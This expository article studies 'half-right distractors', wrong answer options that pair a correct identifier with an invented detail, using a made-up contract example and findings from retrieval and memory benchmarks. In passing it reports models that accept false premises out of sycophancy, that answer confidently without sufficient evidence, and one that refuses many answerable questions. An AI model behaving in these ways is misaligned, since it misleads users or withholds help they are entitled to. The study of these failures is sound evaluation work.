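# Half-right distractors: how a correct identifier joined to an invented detail misleads language models

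## What a half-right distractor is

A half-right distractor is a wrong option in a multiple-choice question that identifies the right person, document, product or event but adds an invented detail about it. Such options matter because people use large language models to answer questions from collections of documents, and an answer with the right name in it is easy to believe. The term is only descriptive, since researchers have written such options without agreeing on a name for them. Most of the relevant experiments put the false statement in a passage or in the question, not in an answer option.

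### An item about a cancelled contract

Suppose a food wholesaler keeps its correspondence in a searchable archive. In a letter dated 30 June, the purchasing manager informs Halden Freight that the wholesaler is ending their delivery contract that day, and gives no reason. The reason is in an internal memo from the quality department: the haulier "whose contract we ended on 30 June" had let the certificate for its refrigerated lorries lapse, and there was no other ground for the decision. Halden's name does not appear in the memo. An examiner who has both documents asks which delivery contract the wholesaler cancelled in June, and why, and offers four options:

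- A. The Halden contract, because the haulier's refrigeration certificate had lapsed.
- B. The Halden contract, because the haulier had raised its prices.
- C. The Orrin contract, because the haulier's refrigeration certificate had lapsed.
- D. The Orrin contract, because the haulier had raised its prices.

Orrin is another haulier, whose contract is still running, and neither document mentions prices. Option A is correct. Option B is the half-right distractor because it has the right contract but a reason the examiner made up. Each option has an identifier, which specifies the contract, and a detail, which is whatever the option adds about that contract.

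Test writers call the question and its introduction the stem, the correct option the key and the incorrect options the distractors (Chiu, Köhn and Wang, 2026, *Plausible and Proper Multiple-Choice Items for Diagnostic Classification*). According to Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *Assessing Distractors in Multiple-Choice Tests*, a distractor has to be incorrect and plausible, and it should differ from the other distractors. A volcanic eruption, for example, would be an incorrect but implausible reason for dropping a haulier. Raina and colleagues measure plausibility as the total probability that a trained reading system places on the wrong options.

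### Retrieval and missing documents

The wholesaler's archive is private, so a model can answer the question reliably only if it is given the right documents. Archives are often too large to include whole, so a search program selects a few passages that resemble the question and adds them to the model's input, and the model answers from those. This is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, which Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Distracting Effect* as a key method for questions that demand a lot of factual knowledge. The search can go wrong on the contract item because the letter, which is about ending a delivery contract, closely resembles the question, while the memo is mostly about refrigeration certificates and may well rank too low to be included.

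*SMMBench* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how AI agents use stored chats, tables, images and files. It defines evidence as spread over several documents when it comes from at least two sources and no single source is enough to determine the answer. Its 1,877 questions need an average of 2.82 sources. To check that each piece of evidence was necessary, Chai, Wang and colleagues hid one piece at a time and kept only the questions that became harder to answer. The contract item would pass because the reason can't be determined without the memo, or the name without the letter.

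The passages that together determine the correct answer are the gold evidence, here the letter and the memo. Partial evidence is an input with some of the gold evidence but too little to settle every part of the answer. Full context is an input with all of it, whether or not other documents surround it. If the model receives the gold evidence and nothing else, the test has a gold-only condition, which simulates perfect retrieval. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) tests models with no evidence, with the full context, with the passages that a search program selects from that context, and with the gold evidence alone. The comparison helps to separate failures of search from failures of reading. For the contract item, the options still open depend on the input as follows:

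| Input | Options still open |
|---|---|
| No evidence | A, B, C, D |
| Partial evidence: letter only | A, B |
| Partial evidence: memo only | A, C |
| Gold-only: letter and memo | A |
| Full context: letter, memo and the rest of the archive | A |

Real tests are less clear-cut than this table. *More Context, Same Budget* (2026) counts a search as complete only if it retrieves every passage in the official supporting set, so a search that misses one passage scores zero, just like one that misses them all. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), the labels for neutral, partial and complete evidence describe only how the experimenters assembled the excerpts, so a reader may still be able to infer the answer from an excerpt labelled partial. Gold evidence can also be insufficient. *CoverSynth* (2026) measured how often a reader model could answer human-written questions from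 their gold evidence alone, and the figure for one collection, TechQA, was 0.61. An error under full context may therefore be the fault of the annotators as well as the model.

### The definition

The correct answer is a pair (*i*, *d*), where *i* is the identifier and *d* is the detail. A half-right distractor is an option (*i*, *d′*) that keeps *i* but replaces *d* with *d′*, a detail of the same type that is false of *i* and appears nowhere in the evidence. In the example, *i* is the Halden contract, *d* is the lapsed certificate, and *d′* is the price rise.

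The closest published method is a prompt in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025). Given a fact about a person, a model must write a similar statement that is plausible but inaccurate, and likely to fool someone with "only superficial knowledge" of the topic. For example, "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" becomes "Barack Obama was born in Kenya", which keeps the person but changes the birthplace. A distractor type in *Programming with Data* (2026) fits the contract item even better. It pairs a correct outcome with a wrong explanation, and is meant to seem plausible to someone who only partly understands the matter.

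The requirement that *d′* be false is easy to miss, because a detail can contrast with the correct one without being false. Another example in the *Calibrating* prompt changes "Wright airplanes were involved in fatal crashes" to "Wright airplanes were praised for their safety", and both statements could be true.

The invented detail must be the type of thing the question asks for, or a reader could reject the option without checking the evidence. A date, for example, can't answer a question that asks for a reason. *HiddenPathQA* (2026), whose questions come from a database of linked entities, swaps one entity in a correct sentence for another of the same type, at most three links away. The detail must also be absent from the evidence. *MMOU* (2026), a test about long videos, makes this distinction in its instructions for wrong options, which specify four that misapply real details from the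 video and five that describe things not in the video, including made-up but realistic details. Only the made-up kind can be half-right distractors, and only if the rest of the option identifies the right thing.

### Errors that look similar

Option D is not a half-right distractor because it is wholly wrong, and anyone who has the letter can dismiss it. Option C also falls outside the definition because it reverses option B, attaching a real reason to the wrong contract.

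If the archive also showed that the wholesaler had dropped Halden once before, in 2019, over prices, option B would contain a true fact about another year. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) describes a real case. The singer Mercedes Sosa published three studio albums between 2000 and 2009 but two between 2001 and 2009. GPT-5 mini was asked about the longer period, given evidence about the shorter one, and answered two. A model can confuse two periods by reading carelessly, but it can't misread a price rise that no document mentions.

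With a misleading passage, the falsehood is in the evidence. *DRNOISE* (2026) leaves a set of true records intact and adds one document that directly asserts a false answer chosen in advance. Such an answer is a lure, and a model that gives it can cite the added document as support. RAG researchers also call some passages "distracting", but these are part of the input, whereas a distractor in the testing sense is one of the answers on offer. Amiraz and colleagues use "distracting" for a passage that is related to the question but irrelevant to its answer. They measure the passage's effect as one minus the probability that the model abstains, meaning that it declines to answer because the passage does not settle the question.

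The falsehood can also come from the user. The question "Why did Halden's price rise make the wholesaler cancel?" has a false premise, which a model may accept out of deference to the user. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studies a similar case, in which the user states a false belief in the prompt. Option B differs from both because the user doesn't endorse it over the other three options.

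Finally, a model might answer only "the Halden contract", which is incomplete but not false. Under the grading instructions in *Lost in the Noise* (2026), an answer that omits the important information but contradicts nothing counts as "not attempted" rather than incorrect. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) tests this difference in models that match text to images. It pairs a short, correct description of an image with the same description plus one plausible false detail, and counts how often a model scores the short one higher. The model should always do this, but adding the false detail can raise the score.

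### Two hard cases

The first hard case is a detail that is true but unsupported. An answer is supported if the supplied evidence states or implies it. Suppose the memo did not rule out other grounds, and Halden's prices had in fact played a part, though nobody wrote this down. Option B would then be true, or at least defensible, so it would not be a half-right distractor, even though a model would have no better grounds for choosing it than before. The examiner could not tell from the documents alone whether the detail was true or invented. The memo in the example excludes any other ground because a sound item needs evidence that rules out the invented detail rather than merely omits it.

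Whether an answer is supported also depends on the input, unlike whether it is true. A model that has only the letter and picks option A gives a correct but unsupported answer. Graders of open-ended answers often check only for support. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) marks an answer incorrect if the model makes up something that is in neither the question nor the supplied knowledge. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) edits an AI agent's reasoning about tax rates to say that the Congressional Budget Office, a real institution, found that over 60% of taxpayers miscalculate their marginal rate. It classes this claim as fabrication because the retrieved sources do not contain it. Neither test has to establish that the invented detail is false, so applying their results to half-right distractors requires some care.

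The second hard case is a detail that is nearly right. "Because the haulier's refrigeration certificate had expired" restates option A. "Because of a problem with the haulier's paperwork" is vague but true. "Because the authorities had revoked the haulier's refrigeration certificate" is false, and is the only half-right distractor of the three. Two published checks help with such cases. *Tracing mechanisms* discards a wrong answer that is a synonym, alias or paraphrase of the correct one. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) checks whether any other option is fully correct on its own, and does not count partially true options. The paperwork answer could pass both checks, but a careful examiner would still drop it.

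Test writers disagree about how close a distractor may come to the truth. *The Impossible Test* (Noever and McKee, 2024) lists "close alternatives", nearly correct answers with a subtle flaw, among its distractor types. *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025) includes a prompt for medical questions that forbids any option a reader could interpret as even partially correct. Read strictly, that rule would exclude option B.

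### Partial knowledge in educational testing

People who write exams would already know this. In *Distractor functioning in modified items for test*, Rodriguez (2014) traces the word "distractor" to Ebel's 1951 work on item writing and explains that it means an option that distracts a student with limited knowledge. In *The features of plausible but incorrect options*, Ludewig (2023) adds that a test taker should be able to rule out a plausible distractor only by using what the test is meant to measure. Option B meets that standard if the test is meant to measure whether a reader has combined both documents.

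Later models of test-taking formalised this idea. In *The Nedelsky model for multiple choice items* (2003), a test taker strikes out the options they recognise as wrong and guesses at random among the rest. Someone who has read only the letter strikes out C and D. The chance of choosing the key rises from one in four to one in two, and so does the chance of choosing the half-right distractor. A language model in this position may not guess evenly. Chiu and colleagues link distractors to particular combinations of skills. One of their items asks for the sample variance of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12. The answer is 10, but a student who divides the sum of squares by five instead of four gets 8, which is one of the options. In their model, a student with none of the relevant combinations picks at random, while a student with some of the skills is likely to choose the distractor that matches them.

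Students who know a little about a topic can be more drawn to a distractor than students who know less or more. *Psychometric Models of Student Conceptions in Science* (Sadler, 1998) analysed an astronomy test that 1,250 students in grades 8 to 12 took before and after a course. One item asked what causes night and day. By the paper's fitted curve, the probability of choosing the correct answer, that the earth spins on its axis, was 0.63 for students of low ability, 0.46 for those of moderate ability and 1.00 for the most able. The students of moderate ability were drawn to the option that the earth moves around the sun. The parallel with option B is loose, because this option is a common misconception built on a true fact rather than an invention.

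### The two claims

Two claims about half-right distractors matter for language models. The first is that these distractors work because evidence is missing: a model given the letter but not the memo can confirm the contract but can't check the reason, so it accepts the invented one. The second is that they still work when nothing is missing, so some models choose option B even when given both the letter and the memo.

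Both kinds of error are common enough to make the claims worth testing. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) reports 6,000 answers by a system that chooses which paragraphs to read, of which 2,758 did not match the reference answer. In 1,248 of these failures the system had missed at least one necessary paragraph, and better search can help only with those. In the other 1,510 it had read every necessary paragraph. Some of the failures are correct answers in different words, which exact matching rejects, and the count does not separate half-right answers from any other kind.

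## How incomplete evidence favours the invented detail

If the search finds the Halden letter but misses the memo, options A and B both remain possible, and a model that has to pick one can only go by which reason sounds more likely. Wholesalers probably drop hauliers over prices more often than over refrigeration certificates, so the invented reason sounds more likely.

### Two options that fit the evidence equally well

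Bayes' rule puts this in numbers. After a model reads some evidence, the odds between two options should equal the odds beforehand, multiplied by how much better one option predicts the evidence than the other does. Write *p*(*d*) and *p*(*d′*) for the probabilities that the model gives to the true and the invented detail before it reads anything about the reason. Then

P(A | letter) / P(B | letter) = [P(letter | A) / P(letter | B)] × [*p*(*d*) / *p*(*d′*)]

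If the purchasing manager would have written the same letter for either reason, the first fraction on the right is 1. Options C and D now have a probability of zero, so A and B share the whole between them:

P(correct) = *p*(*d*) / [*p*(*d*) + *p*(*d′*)]

The model's chance of choosing the correct option is one half if the true and invented details are equally typical, and less than one half if the invented detail is more typical. If a model assigns a probability of 0.05 to a lapsed certificate (the true detail) and 0.20 to a price rise (the invented one), its chance of choosing correctly is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 0.2. This is lower than the 0.25 chance from a blind guess among four options.

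If the same model had no letter and no other information about which haulier was involved, it would choose A with a probability of 0.1 and B with a probability of 0.4. The letter doubles the chance of a correct answer, to 0.2, but also doubles the chance of choosing the half-right distractor, to 0.8.

The formula assumes that a model chooses options in proportion to their probabilities. If a model always picks the most likely option instead, its accuracy on a test will be the share of items in which the true detail is more typical than the invented one. The formula also assumes that the letter gives no hint of the reason, which is rarely quite true. Here the wholesaler ended the contract on the day of the letter, which fits a safety problem better than a price dispute. If a manager were four times as likely to write such an abrupt letter about a lapsed certificate as about prices, options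 A and B would be equally likely again.

The way people write tests tends to make an invented detail more typical than the true one, though this isn't guaranteed. The examiner chooses the invented detail because it is plausible, while the true detail may be odd. Some test writers deliberately exploit gaps in the evidence. In *SEABED* (2026), a test of reasoning about Southeast Asian audio, the instructions for questions that span several segments call for distractors that combine some but not all of the required facts. Those distractors rearrange real facts instead of inventing new ones, but they also depend on the listener having only part of the evidence.

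### The effect on a whole test

Suppose a search program finds all the evidence for 60% of the questions in a test, evidence for only the identifier in another 30%, and nothing for the remaining 10%. Each question has three half-right or wholly wrong distractors like those in the contract item. The model answers 95% of questions correctly when it has all the evidence, 30% when it has evidence for only the identifier, and 25% when it has nothing and guesses.

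| Evidence found | Share of questions | Accuracy | Errors, as a share of all questions | The same, if every distractor named a wrong identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 60% | 95% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Identifier only | 30% | 30% | 21.0% | 1.5% |
| Nothing | 10% | 25% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Total | 100% | 68.5% | 31.5% | 12.0% |

The formula gives the middle figure of 30% when the invented detail is two and a third times as probable as the true one. Those questions make up less than a third of the test but account for two thirds of the errors. Only 3 of the 31.5 points of error occur when the model has all the evidence, and those must have another cause.

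If the examiner replaces every half-right distractor with an option about a different contract, the letter alone rules out all three wrong options. Accuracy on the middle group then rises to about 95% and the total to 88%, although the model has no new evidence about why the wholesaler cancelled. In 28.5 of those 88 points, it has no evidence for the correct reason and picks it only because it is attached to the right name. The final score alone therefore doesn't show whether a model found the evidence or just eliminated the other options.

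### Relevant evidence and sufficient evidence

A search can return good passages and still leave the model in this position. Most search programs score each passage separately, so a dozen other letters about delivery contracts could rank above the memo. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency*, borrow a distinction from legal scholarship to describe the problem. An item of evidence is relevant if it bears on a claim, whereas a body of evidence is sufficient if, taken together, it supports a finding. For a question *q* and a set of retrieved records *E*, they define sufficiency as

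S(*q*, *E*) = 1 if a reader can determine the correct answer from *q* and the text of *E*, and 0 otherwise.

One example comes from LongMemEval-S, a set of 500 questions about long chat histories. A user asked how many days a remote shutter release took to arrive, having mentioned ordering it on 5 February in one conversation and receiving it on 10 February in another. The search returned only records on the right subject, including the order and other messages about photography, but the arrival ranked too low to be included. The assistant then gave an answer about selling an old tripod.

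A common measure counts a hit if the search returns at least one record that the annotators marked as part of the answer, so the order alone would count. When Li and colleagues tested an adapted version of the memory system A-Mem, it scored a hit on 82.2% of the LongMemEval-S questions, but only 38.0% of its retrieved sets were sufficient. An adapted version of Mem0, another memory system, had fewer hits (64.8%) but more sufficient sets (48.0%). On a second collection, LoCoMo, the best method they tried retrieved a sufficient set for 30.3% of the questions that needed several linked facts, though there were only 33 such questions.

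Two language models judged whether each set of evidence was sufficient, given the question and the reference answer, and a third settled their disagreements. No human labelled any of the sets. A separate judge marked 68.6% of the adapted A-Mem's answers to the LongMemEval-S questions correct, although only 38.0% of its evidence sets were judged sufficient. Some of those answers may have been lucky, but that judge was also told to grade generously and accept an answer that touched on the right topic.

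*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if the information in it yields some plausible answer to the question. Knowing that Bob's mother was born in New York, for instance, is insufficient for a question about Bob's own birthplace. The researchers labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with 93% of the labels. A system could run this check while in use, since it needs only the question and the context, not the correct answer. However, a context can pass by supporting a false answer.

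Both definitions have only two values, so a model that has only the letter and a model that has nothing count as equally uninformed. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (Sato, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) uses four levels of evidence for each question. At level 0, the context does not support the answer. At level 1, the context is partial, with the right names or topic but without a fact that connects them to the answer. At level 2, it is just sufficient, and level 3 adds redundant material. The boundary is the lowest level that supports the answer, which is level 2 by construction. A model handles the question well if it abstains below the boundary and starts to answer at it. For the contract item, the letter alone would be level 1.

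### What models do without sufficient evidence

Joren and colleagues applied their check to three existing question sets and found that models often answered when they should have abstained. In one set, MuSiQue, each question needs two to four linked facts, and 55.4% of the contexts were insufficient even though the passages come with the questions. Across the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieved passages but on only 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 100% to 18.6%. Part of that drop is appropriate, because the passages answered many of the questions. But when the context was insufficient, models gave wrong answers more often than they abstained, particularly on questions that needed several facts.

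However, models in the same study correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Some of these questions had a yes-or-no answer or only two candidates, such as which of two bands has more members. In other cases, a model supplied the missing fact from its training. Insufficient context therefore doesn't reliably predict an error on any one question, but it does mean that whatever the model adds comes from outside the documents.

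Those models are now old, and later experiments control more carefully what is missing. For *RefusalBench* (2026), Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues took questions that could be answered from their passages and damaged them in 176 ways, for example by removing a critical fact. They asked more than 30 models either to answer or to refuse and say why. The best model refused for the right reason in 73.0% of the cases that called for refusal when each question came with one document, and in 47.4% when it came with several.

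These percentages overstate how often models invent answers, because a model that refused but gave the wrong reason also scored zero. When a critical fact was missing, the models still answered an average of 11.5% of the time with a single document and 56.9% of the time with several. The two sets of questions differ in other ways too, so the number of documents may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is what one would expect if plenty of relevant text made an incomplete set look complete. Models can also be too cautious. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made on the single-document test, but refused over 60% of the questions it could have answered. Neither test offered answer options or half-right distractors, so the results show that models will answer without the missing fact, but not that they prefer a particular invention.

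Other experiments use questions that the evidence only partly covers. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, generated 3,048 questions, each from two to six passages. At least one passage per question came from a recent article outside the collection that the system could search. A question was partly unanswerable if its other passages were in the collection and fully unanswerable if none were. The researchers then checked that the ten passages in the collection most relevant to each question could not answer it. Systems built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-4o gave an acceptable response to only 23% to 28% of the questions, and the share fell as the number of linked facts rose. These figures combine partly and fully unanswerable questions, so they can't show which were harder.

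Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, used three-part questions with reference material that covered one, two or all of the parts, and scored each part separately. Much of the partial material was deliberately written to invite an unsupported conclusion. In a case about visas, it stated that an applicant must pay the UK's health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement to healthcare as the applicant. It did not state what the payment covers, but a reader might easily conclude that healthcare is then free for the whole family. Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on about 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on about 90%.

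These rates fell to 0% and 6% with an added one-sentence instruction to answer only from the material and to say when it did not cover something. The high rates therefore reflect the two models' default behaviour with reference material, not an inability to notice a gap. The study is small, with 30 cases by a single author, and it counts claims as unsupported even if they are true. Only some of the claims would make half-right distractors.

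Some systems that store a user's past conversations are good at recognising when information is completely missing. In *MemTrace*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 15,422 questions to 13 such systems, and some of those with a separate memory store declined almost every question about a fact that nobody had mentioned. Declining is easier in that case because the search returns nothing close to the subject. When systems failed, the evidence had been retrievable about ten times as often as it had been missing. This ratio may understate how often systems lacked the evidence they needed, because the researchers counted evidence as retrievable if their own simple search program could reach the conversation that contained it. The system being tested may not have retrieved that conversation, and one conversation may not have been enough, especially for questions about how a fact had changed over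 time.

More accurate systems may also give less warning when they are wrong. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), another evaluation of memory for AI agents, 93.9% of the most accurate system's errors were specific wrong answers rather than abstentions, compared with 62.7% for the least accurate system. The most accurate system still gave the fewest invented answers overall.

### Partial evidence compared with none

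If the probability account is right, a model should be more willing to answer when it has part of the evidence than when it has text that is only on the same topic. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* compared the two by giving four models either on-topic text or excerpts from genuine evidence documents, neither of which contained the answer. With the genuine excerpts, abstention fell from 57.8% to 42.6% for Gemma, from 41.8% to 27.9% for Qwen3.5 and from 31.9% to 21.2% for gpt-oss. Nemotron hardly ever abstained on either kind of text. Most of these conversations also contained an earlier wrong answer, which complicates the comparison. The partial evidence also helped in one respect, since models that committed to an answer repeated the earlier mistake less often than they did with the on-topic text.

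The closest test of this trap uses multiple-choice questions. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) asked which disease a drug treats or should not be used for, and offered five diseases and a sixth option, "Not enough information to tell". The accompanying page named the correct disease, only the broader family it belongs to, or neither. In the main analysis, all four wrong diseases were close relatives of the correct one. When the page names only the family, the family corresponds to the correct identifier, and the exact disease corresponds to the detail that the page leaves open. The wrong options are real diseases, but nothing on the page connects them with the drug.

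For the antibiotic moxifloxacin, the page stated only that the drug treats pneumonia, and the recorded answer was *Klebsiella* pneumonia. All five models in the study chose some form of bacterial pneumonia instead of declining to answer. Averaged over the three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a page that named neither the disease nor its family raised the rate of declining by 28.5 percentage points compared with no page. A page that named only the family raised it by 14.7 points. The models therefore answered 13.8 points more often when the page named the family, with wrong answers making up 7.7 points and correct answers 6.1. When these models answered, they were right 84% to 95% of the time if the page named the disease, but 45% to 59% of the time if it named only the family.

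The questions in these groups concern different drugs, so Rayeed and colleagues also edited the pages for 130 questions. They either deleted every sentence that named the correct disease or replaced the disease's name with its family's name. The models declined to answer 17.4 points less often when the page gave the family name, and they gave 5.1 points more wrong answers. Since the question and options were the same, the family name must have caused the change. The effect was similar for questions about which species eat, infest or pollinate which others. When the page named only the genus or family, precision was 22% to 28%, little better than the 20% expected from choosing at random among the five species.

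In a further experiment, Rayeed and colleagues took drugs whose pages named only a disease family, and for each drug they listed all the diseases in that family, usually about 14. Qwen2.5-7B picked a correct disease 35.9% of the time. A rule that ignored the drug and always picked the disease with the most research papers was right 46.8% of the time. Choosing the most common answer is therefore a sensible strategy in general, but it fails on unusual facts. Most of the wrong answers in this experiment were better-studied relatives of the correct disease, such as ovarian carcinoma in place of a rarer ovarian tumour. A test that pairs unusual true details with familiar invented ones is made up of the cases where this strategy fails.

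### When a guess counts as an error

One could object that a model does nothing wrong when it chooses option B based on the letter alone. If the test awards a point for the correct option and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, the best strategy is to guess the most likely option. A sensible person who had seen only the letter would do the same. If so, the 21 points of error in the middle row of the invented example are due to the search, and perhaps the examiner, rather than the model's reasoning.

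The objection succeeds for a test of that kind, but it weakens once a model can decline to answer and loses points for being wrong. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *c* points and declining scores zero. Answering then raises the expected score only if the probability of being right exceeds *c* / (1 + *c*), which is one half when *c* is 1 and three quarters when *c* is 3. A model that gives option B a probability of 0.8 would answer in both cases. Whether that is a mistake depends on how often such choices are right. If they are right 80% of the time across ordinary cases, the model's confidence is justified and this case is just unusual. If they are right much less often, the model is overconfident. A fair check needs facts that were not selected for being unusual, because such a selection can make any reader look overconfident.

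The disease questions come fairly close to such a check, because they offered a way to decline and drew their facts from an existing database. About 44% of the extra answers that the family name prompted were correct, so they were worth giving only if a wrong answer did less than about 0.8 times as much harm as a correct one did good. For a question about medicines, the harm is surely greater. But the models did not know how their answers would be scored and may have assumed there was no penalty for guessing.

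Rayeed and colleagues gave the models an alternative to guessing by telling them to decline whenever the page named only a broad category. On those pages the models declined 15.2 points more often, but they also declined 9.1 points more often on pages that named the exact disease. The instruction made them more cautious in general but didn't teach them to tell a family from one of its members. Their confidence didn't reveal the errors either. In the models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, wrong guesses from family-only pages had an average probability of 0.77 to 0.99. These are small models, and stronger ones may do better. But a forced choice can't explain the answers that the models in the study gave with high confidence after being told to decline.

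## Errors that remain when all the evidence is supplied

The second claim about half-right distractors is that some models choose the price rise even when they have both the Halden letter and the memo, which would mean that missing evidence isn't the whole explanation. One way to look for this weakness is to supply everything a question requires and count the errors that remain. Error rates range from almost zero on simple two-fact questions to well over half on the hardest tasks. But these counts don't show whether plausible inventions caused the errors.

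### Three kinds of perfect retrieval

"Perfect retrieval" can describe three different inputs. The first, the gold-only condition, contains just the letter and the memo. The second mixes these two with other documents, perhaps twenty unrelated letters, so the model has to pick them out. The third contains the whole archive, so the model also has to do the searching that a search program would otherwise do. The evidence is complete in all three, but the memo is easier to overlook when there is more other text.

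Nahid and Rafiei (2025), in *PRISM*, tested GPT-4o with the gold evidence alone and with the gold evidence among other passages. They used 500 questions from each of three collections whose questions need several linked facts. With all the candidate passages in the input (ten per question in HotpotQA, 20 in MuSiQue), the model's answers matched the reference exactly for 44.2% of the questions in HotpotQA, 43.2% in 2WikiMultiHopQA and 19.8% in MuSiQue. With the gold evidence alone, the figures rose to 64.8%, 61.4% and 38.8%. The irrelevant passages therefore lowered the exact-match rate by about 20 percentage points, even in fairly short inputs.

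Accuracy can fall further when a model receives the whole collection. Three of the 13 memory systems that Long and colleagues tested were models that read the user's entire conversation history. Given that history, Gemini 3 Flash failed 224 questions in one sample of 279. GPT-4o mini, an older model, answered 80.4% of those 224 correctly when given only the gold evidence.

Searching the right source is a weaker condition than having all the evidence supplied. In *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 1,680 open-ended questions to RetailRAG, a system that searches the records of a simulated shop. The system plans a chain of lookups across five tables and three collections of text, and repairs steps that fail. One question is about the average review rating of the seller who promoted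 a certain brand of mixed vegetables. To answer it, the system has to find the seller in the sales scripts before it can look up the ratings.

Qwen3.6-Plus, the best of the ten models that Choi and colleagues tried in RetailRAG, answered 51.1% of the questions correctly. It did better at choosing which tables and texts to search, scoring 0.658 on a scale from 0 to 1. Choi and colleagues correctly infer that a system can choose the right sources and still fail the question. But such a failure may still be a failure of search, because the table of orders alone has 6,378 rows and a query with the wrong filter will return the wrong ones. The 51.1% therefore doesn't measure how well models use complete evidence.

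### SMMBench

Chai and colleagues did run a gold-only test. Most of their questions are multiple choice, with evidence split across independent sources, much as in the contract item. They started with 17,115 questions from nine public datasets. GPT-4.1 checked whether the evidence settled the recorded answer, which removed nearly half of the questions. A check that each piece of evidence was necessary cut the rest to 1,877. They then scattered the evidence among simulated group chats, private chats and files. Sources average 831 messages, of which about one in 45 is relevant.

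The test has five tasks. Single-hop questions need one step of reasoning from several pieces of evidence, and multi-hop questions need a chain of steps. Conflict questions come with an outdated statement and a newer one that replaces it. Preference questions ask what a particular person would like or do. All of these questions have four answer options. In the fifth task, function calling, the model writes a command for a software tool and scores only if the command matches the reference exactly.

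In a side experiment on the roles of text and images, Chai and colleagues gave the full evidence to two models, Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct and GPT-4.1. Their main results give gold-only scores for the Qwen model alone, which also answered with evidence from various search and memory systems. Of those systems, one called HMRAG did best overall:

| Task | Questions | Correct with gold evidence alone | Correct with HMRAG |
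|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 572 | 87.5% | 81.3% |
| Multi-hop | 144 | 77.7% | 71.5% |
| Conflict | 472 | 83.7% | 51.9% |
| Preference | 581 | 97.0% | 30.8% |
| Function calling | 108 | 27.8% | 11.1% |

Even with the gold evidence, the model failed about 11% of the multiple-choice questions. Almost all of HMRAG's errors on preference questions disappeared with this evidence. On multi-hop questions, accuracy rose by only six points, and the number of errors fell by only about a fifth. The remaining multi-hop errors are the study's best sign of a cause other than missing evidence, but there were only roughly 32 of them, all from a single model.

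A language model wrote the wrong options. It was instructed to write three that were plausible but incorrect, similar to the correct answer in format and length, and not "too far-fetched". It was not instructed to join a correct identifier to an invented detail, and few options in the published examples do so. For example, the options for a question about tourism are the Czech Republic, Denmark, Spain and Croatia. Each is only a name, so it is right or wrong as a whole.

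Another question shows a picture of the wrestler John Cena and asks for the person's nationality. The wrong answers "Panamanian" and "Mexican" resemble half-right distractors, since the question determines who the person is and each answer gives an invented detail about him. The remaining wrong answer, "Canadian", comes from an outdated message in the evidence. A model that picks it makes a different mistake by relying on a false passage.

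Chai and colleagues don't report which wrong options the model chose. They used GPT-4.1 to assign a cause to each of 600 errors, but these errors came from the search and memory systems, not from the gold-only test. Some necessary evidence was missing in 68.5% of them. In 16.5% the model had the necessary evidence but failed to combine it, in 6.8% it followed outdated evidence, and the other 8.2% were faulty commands. The list of causes doesn't include invented details.

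Some of the errors may come from models declining to answer, which the instructions allow, rather than choosing a wrong option. One memory system scored 3.8% on the multi-hop questions, where random guessing would score 25%, so it probably declined often or gave answers in the wrong format. SMMBench therefore can't show whether models err by choosing half-right options.

Strict scoring may exaggerate the function-calling failure, which looks like the worst, with only 30 correct commands out of 108. For example, one reference command looks up "hydrocortisone cream 1%". A command that looked up "hydrocortisone" would score zero even if the tool returned the right information. A command with a formatting mistake would also score zero. A command that named the right tool but invented one of its settings would be much like a half-right answer, but the analysis of failures groups that mistake with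 choosing the wrong tool and writing a malformed command.

### Tests in which complete evidence removes most errors

Long and colleagues supplied the gold evidence directly for some of their hardest questions. Their 13 systems had averaged 16.9% correct on 80 questions about how a fact had changed over time. With the gold evidence, GPT-4o mini answered 82.5% of them correctly, including 85.0% of the half that every system had got wrong. On 40 hard questions about a single present or past state, accuracy rose from 8.5% to 80.0%. GPT-4.1 mini, another small model, did slightly worse, answering 70% to 75% of each group correctly.

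It is hard to say how many of the remaining failures are real errors, because the answers were open-ended and GPT-4o graded them. When a second model regraded a sample from the main test, the two disagreed about correctness on 6 of 24 questions about how a fact had changed. Only 14 of the 80 answers (17.5%) were still graded wrong, and uncertain grading could account for a good part of those.

Long and colleagues conclude that the main problem is using evidence rather than finding it, because the 13 systems failed 69% to 88% of the 279 questions for which a simple search program could reach the right conversation. But a model usually answered correctly when it received only the relevant facts, so most of the failures seem to arise between finding the conversation and giving the model the right facts from it.

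Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, reach the opposite conclusion. They used 50 questions about news articles, each with two to four gold facts from different articles. When they put the gold articles among 20 others, GPT-5 answered 86% correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 82% and Gemini 3 Flash answered 78%. When a search program instead picked ten passages from the collection's 609 articles, the models answered 60%, 48% and 44% correctly, respectively. Those ten passages contained every gold fact for only 28% of the questions.

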